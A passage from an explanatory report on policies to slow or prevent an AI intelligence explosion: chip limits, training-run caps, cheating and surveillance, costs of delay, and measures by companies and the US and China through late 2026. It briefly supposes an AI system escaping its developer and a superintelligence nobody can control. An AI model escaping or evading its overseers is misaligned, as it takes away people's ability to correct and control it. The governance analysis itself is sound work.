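Freezing the number of chips would prevent a software intelligence explosion only if a shortage of computing power holds research back, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data whether it does.

A limit on the size of each training run would be even weaker. Under the 10²⁴ limit, the company with 100,000 H100s could still complete more than 1,500 maximum-size runs every year. Each run would also achieve more as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, in a little under six years a permitted run could match a run about 500 times as large today. In Chan and colleagues' example of full automation, the same improvement takes 17 months.

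Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress in one step. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better general-purpose AI as well, although they dislike restricting research. They would permit medium-sized training runs only with approved methods.

Removing most of the chips would have a much larger effect. In the growth model, fewer chips mean fewer AI researchers. If states removed nine-tenths of the chips, software would at first improve about 25 times more slowly with λ at 1.40. The 17 months would become about 35 years. With λ at 0.7 and the same returns to research effort, improvement would slow only fivefold, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 13 years instead of 32 months. The acceleration would still come eventually, because r stays the same, but institutions would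 have far more time to prepare. Some people who have discussed Plan A would rely mainly on heavily restricting the chip supply, and expect to gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

That would also take away much of the AI people already use. Scher and colleagues chose to let existing chips run under supervision so that people could keep using current models. They acknowledge the risk that a country could abandon the agreement and build superintelligence before others could stop it. Without the chips and the factories that make them, building superintelligence might take a decade or more.

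### Secret projects, abuse and lost benefits

A state could sign an agreement and cheat. At the 2025 price, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, and its electricity use would not stand out in an industrial area. It could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in less than three days. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If members of the agreement found a secret project, they would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and might then disrupt the project directly. Scher and colleagues find it hard to predict how well these responses would work.

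A halt is more vulnerable to cheating than pacing is. If everyone else has stopped, even a slow secret project will eventually take the lead, but if honest developers continue at a limited pace, the secret project has to advance faster than they do, probably with fewer chips and people. Someone who fears cheating therefore has a reason to prefer pacing, unless she thinks even slow progress is too dangerous.

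The powers needed to catch cheats could be abused. Under the halt, governments would track computers, monitor researchers and decide which questions people may study. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. This argument is in tension with their belief that developers are not on track to align superintelligence. If nobody can control it, it won't give anyone lasting power, and the case for surveillance has to rest on the risk of extinction. They suggest limiting abuse through international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency, which would also make the milder proposals safer.

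Delaying better AI would lead to more deaths if that AI would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it for ten years, as in Plan A, would result in about 60 million more deaths, or 0.7% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if it would remove even a tenth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should refuse even if the delay would remove all of it.

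People would give up less during the delay if useful AI kept improving. Scher and colleagues would allow AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says output might double every year even during Plan A's slowdown. In the Plan A scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. No large economy has grown that fast, so these numbers are weak evidence that a slowdown would sacrifice little.

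### What companies and states had done by December 2026

Most government action so far has responded to worries other than an intelligence explosion. The strongest American measures restricted the release of particular models. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. So the US government can act quickly against a finished product, but restricting who may use a model doesn't by itself stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

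On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. These are general safeguards, as useful against hacking or misuse as against runaway self-improvement. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, which leaves little room for a treaty like MIRI's while he is president. ("SI" is the administration's preferred abbreviation for superintelligence, which it uses for AI in general.)

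In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which had begun a month before that promise, were far from the nuclear model, in which a power plant's resident inspector has legal backing. METR was there by agreement, its access was restricted, and Anthropic could redact the report.

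Some laws cover AI that companies use internally. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it doesn't require figures on how much research AI does, so a developer could comply without revealing whether its progress was accelerating. Chan and colleagues find this kind of gap in California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

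In June Amodei called for a federal system that would go further. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Amodei released a legislative proposal on testing with the essay and promised substantial money to support it. It is one of the few legislative proposals to name automated AI research as a danger. But testing before release would come too late if the company had already used the model internally for months, so models would also have to be tested before internal use.

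Some members of Congress also support stronger measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. That worry, like MIRI's, doesn't depend on how fast such systems arrive.

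American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Days later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

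It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting, since press reports of the Trump-Xi summit focus on the leaders' own talks. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue as a way for the two countries to share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

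The most specific result was an agreement between the two leaders that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA adds that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Even if both sides honour it, it doesn't limit AI research. An incident channel is more relevant, because an AI system escaping its developer might be the first outward sign of an acceleration. However, neither country has to report how fast its research is going.

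The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Neither side would have to believe that an intelligence explosion is likely or agree in advance to slow down, but they would have to work together on technology they are trying to keep from each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
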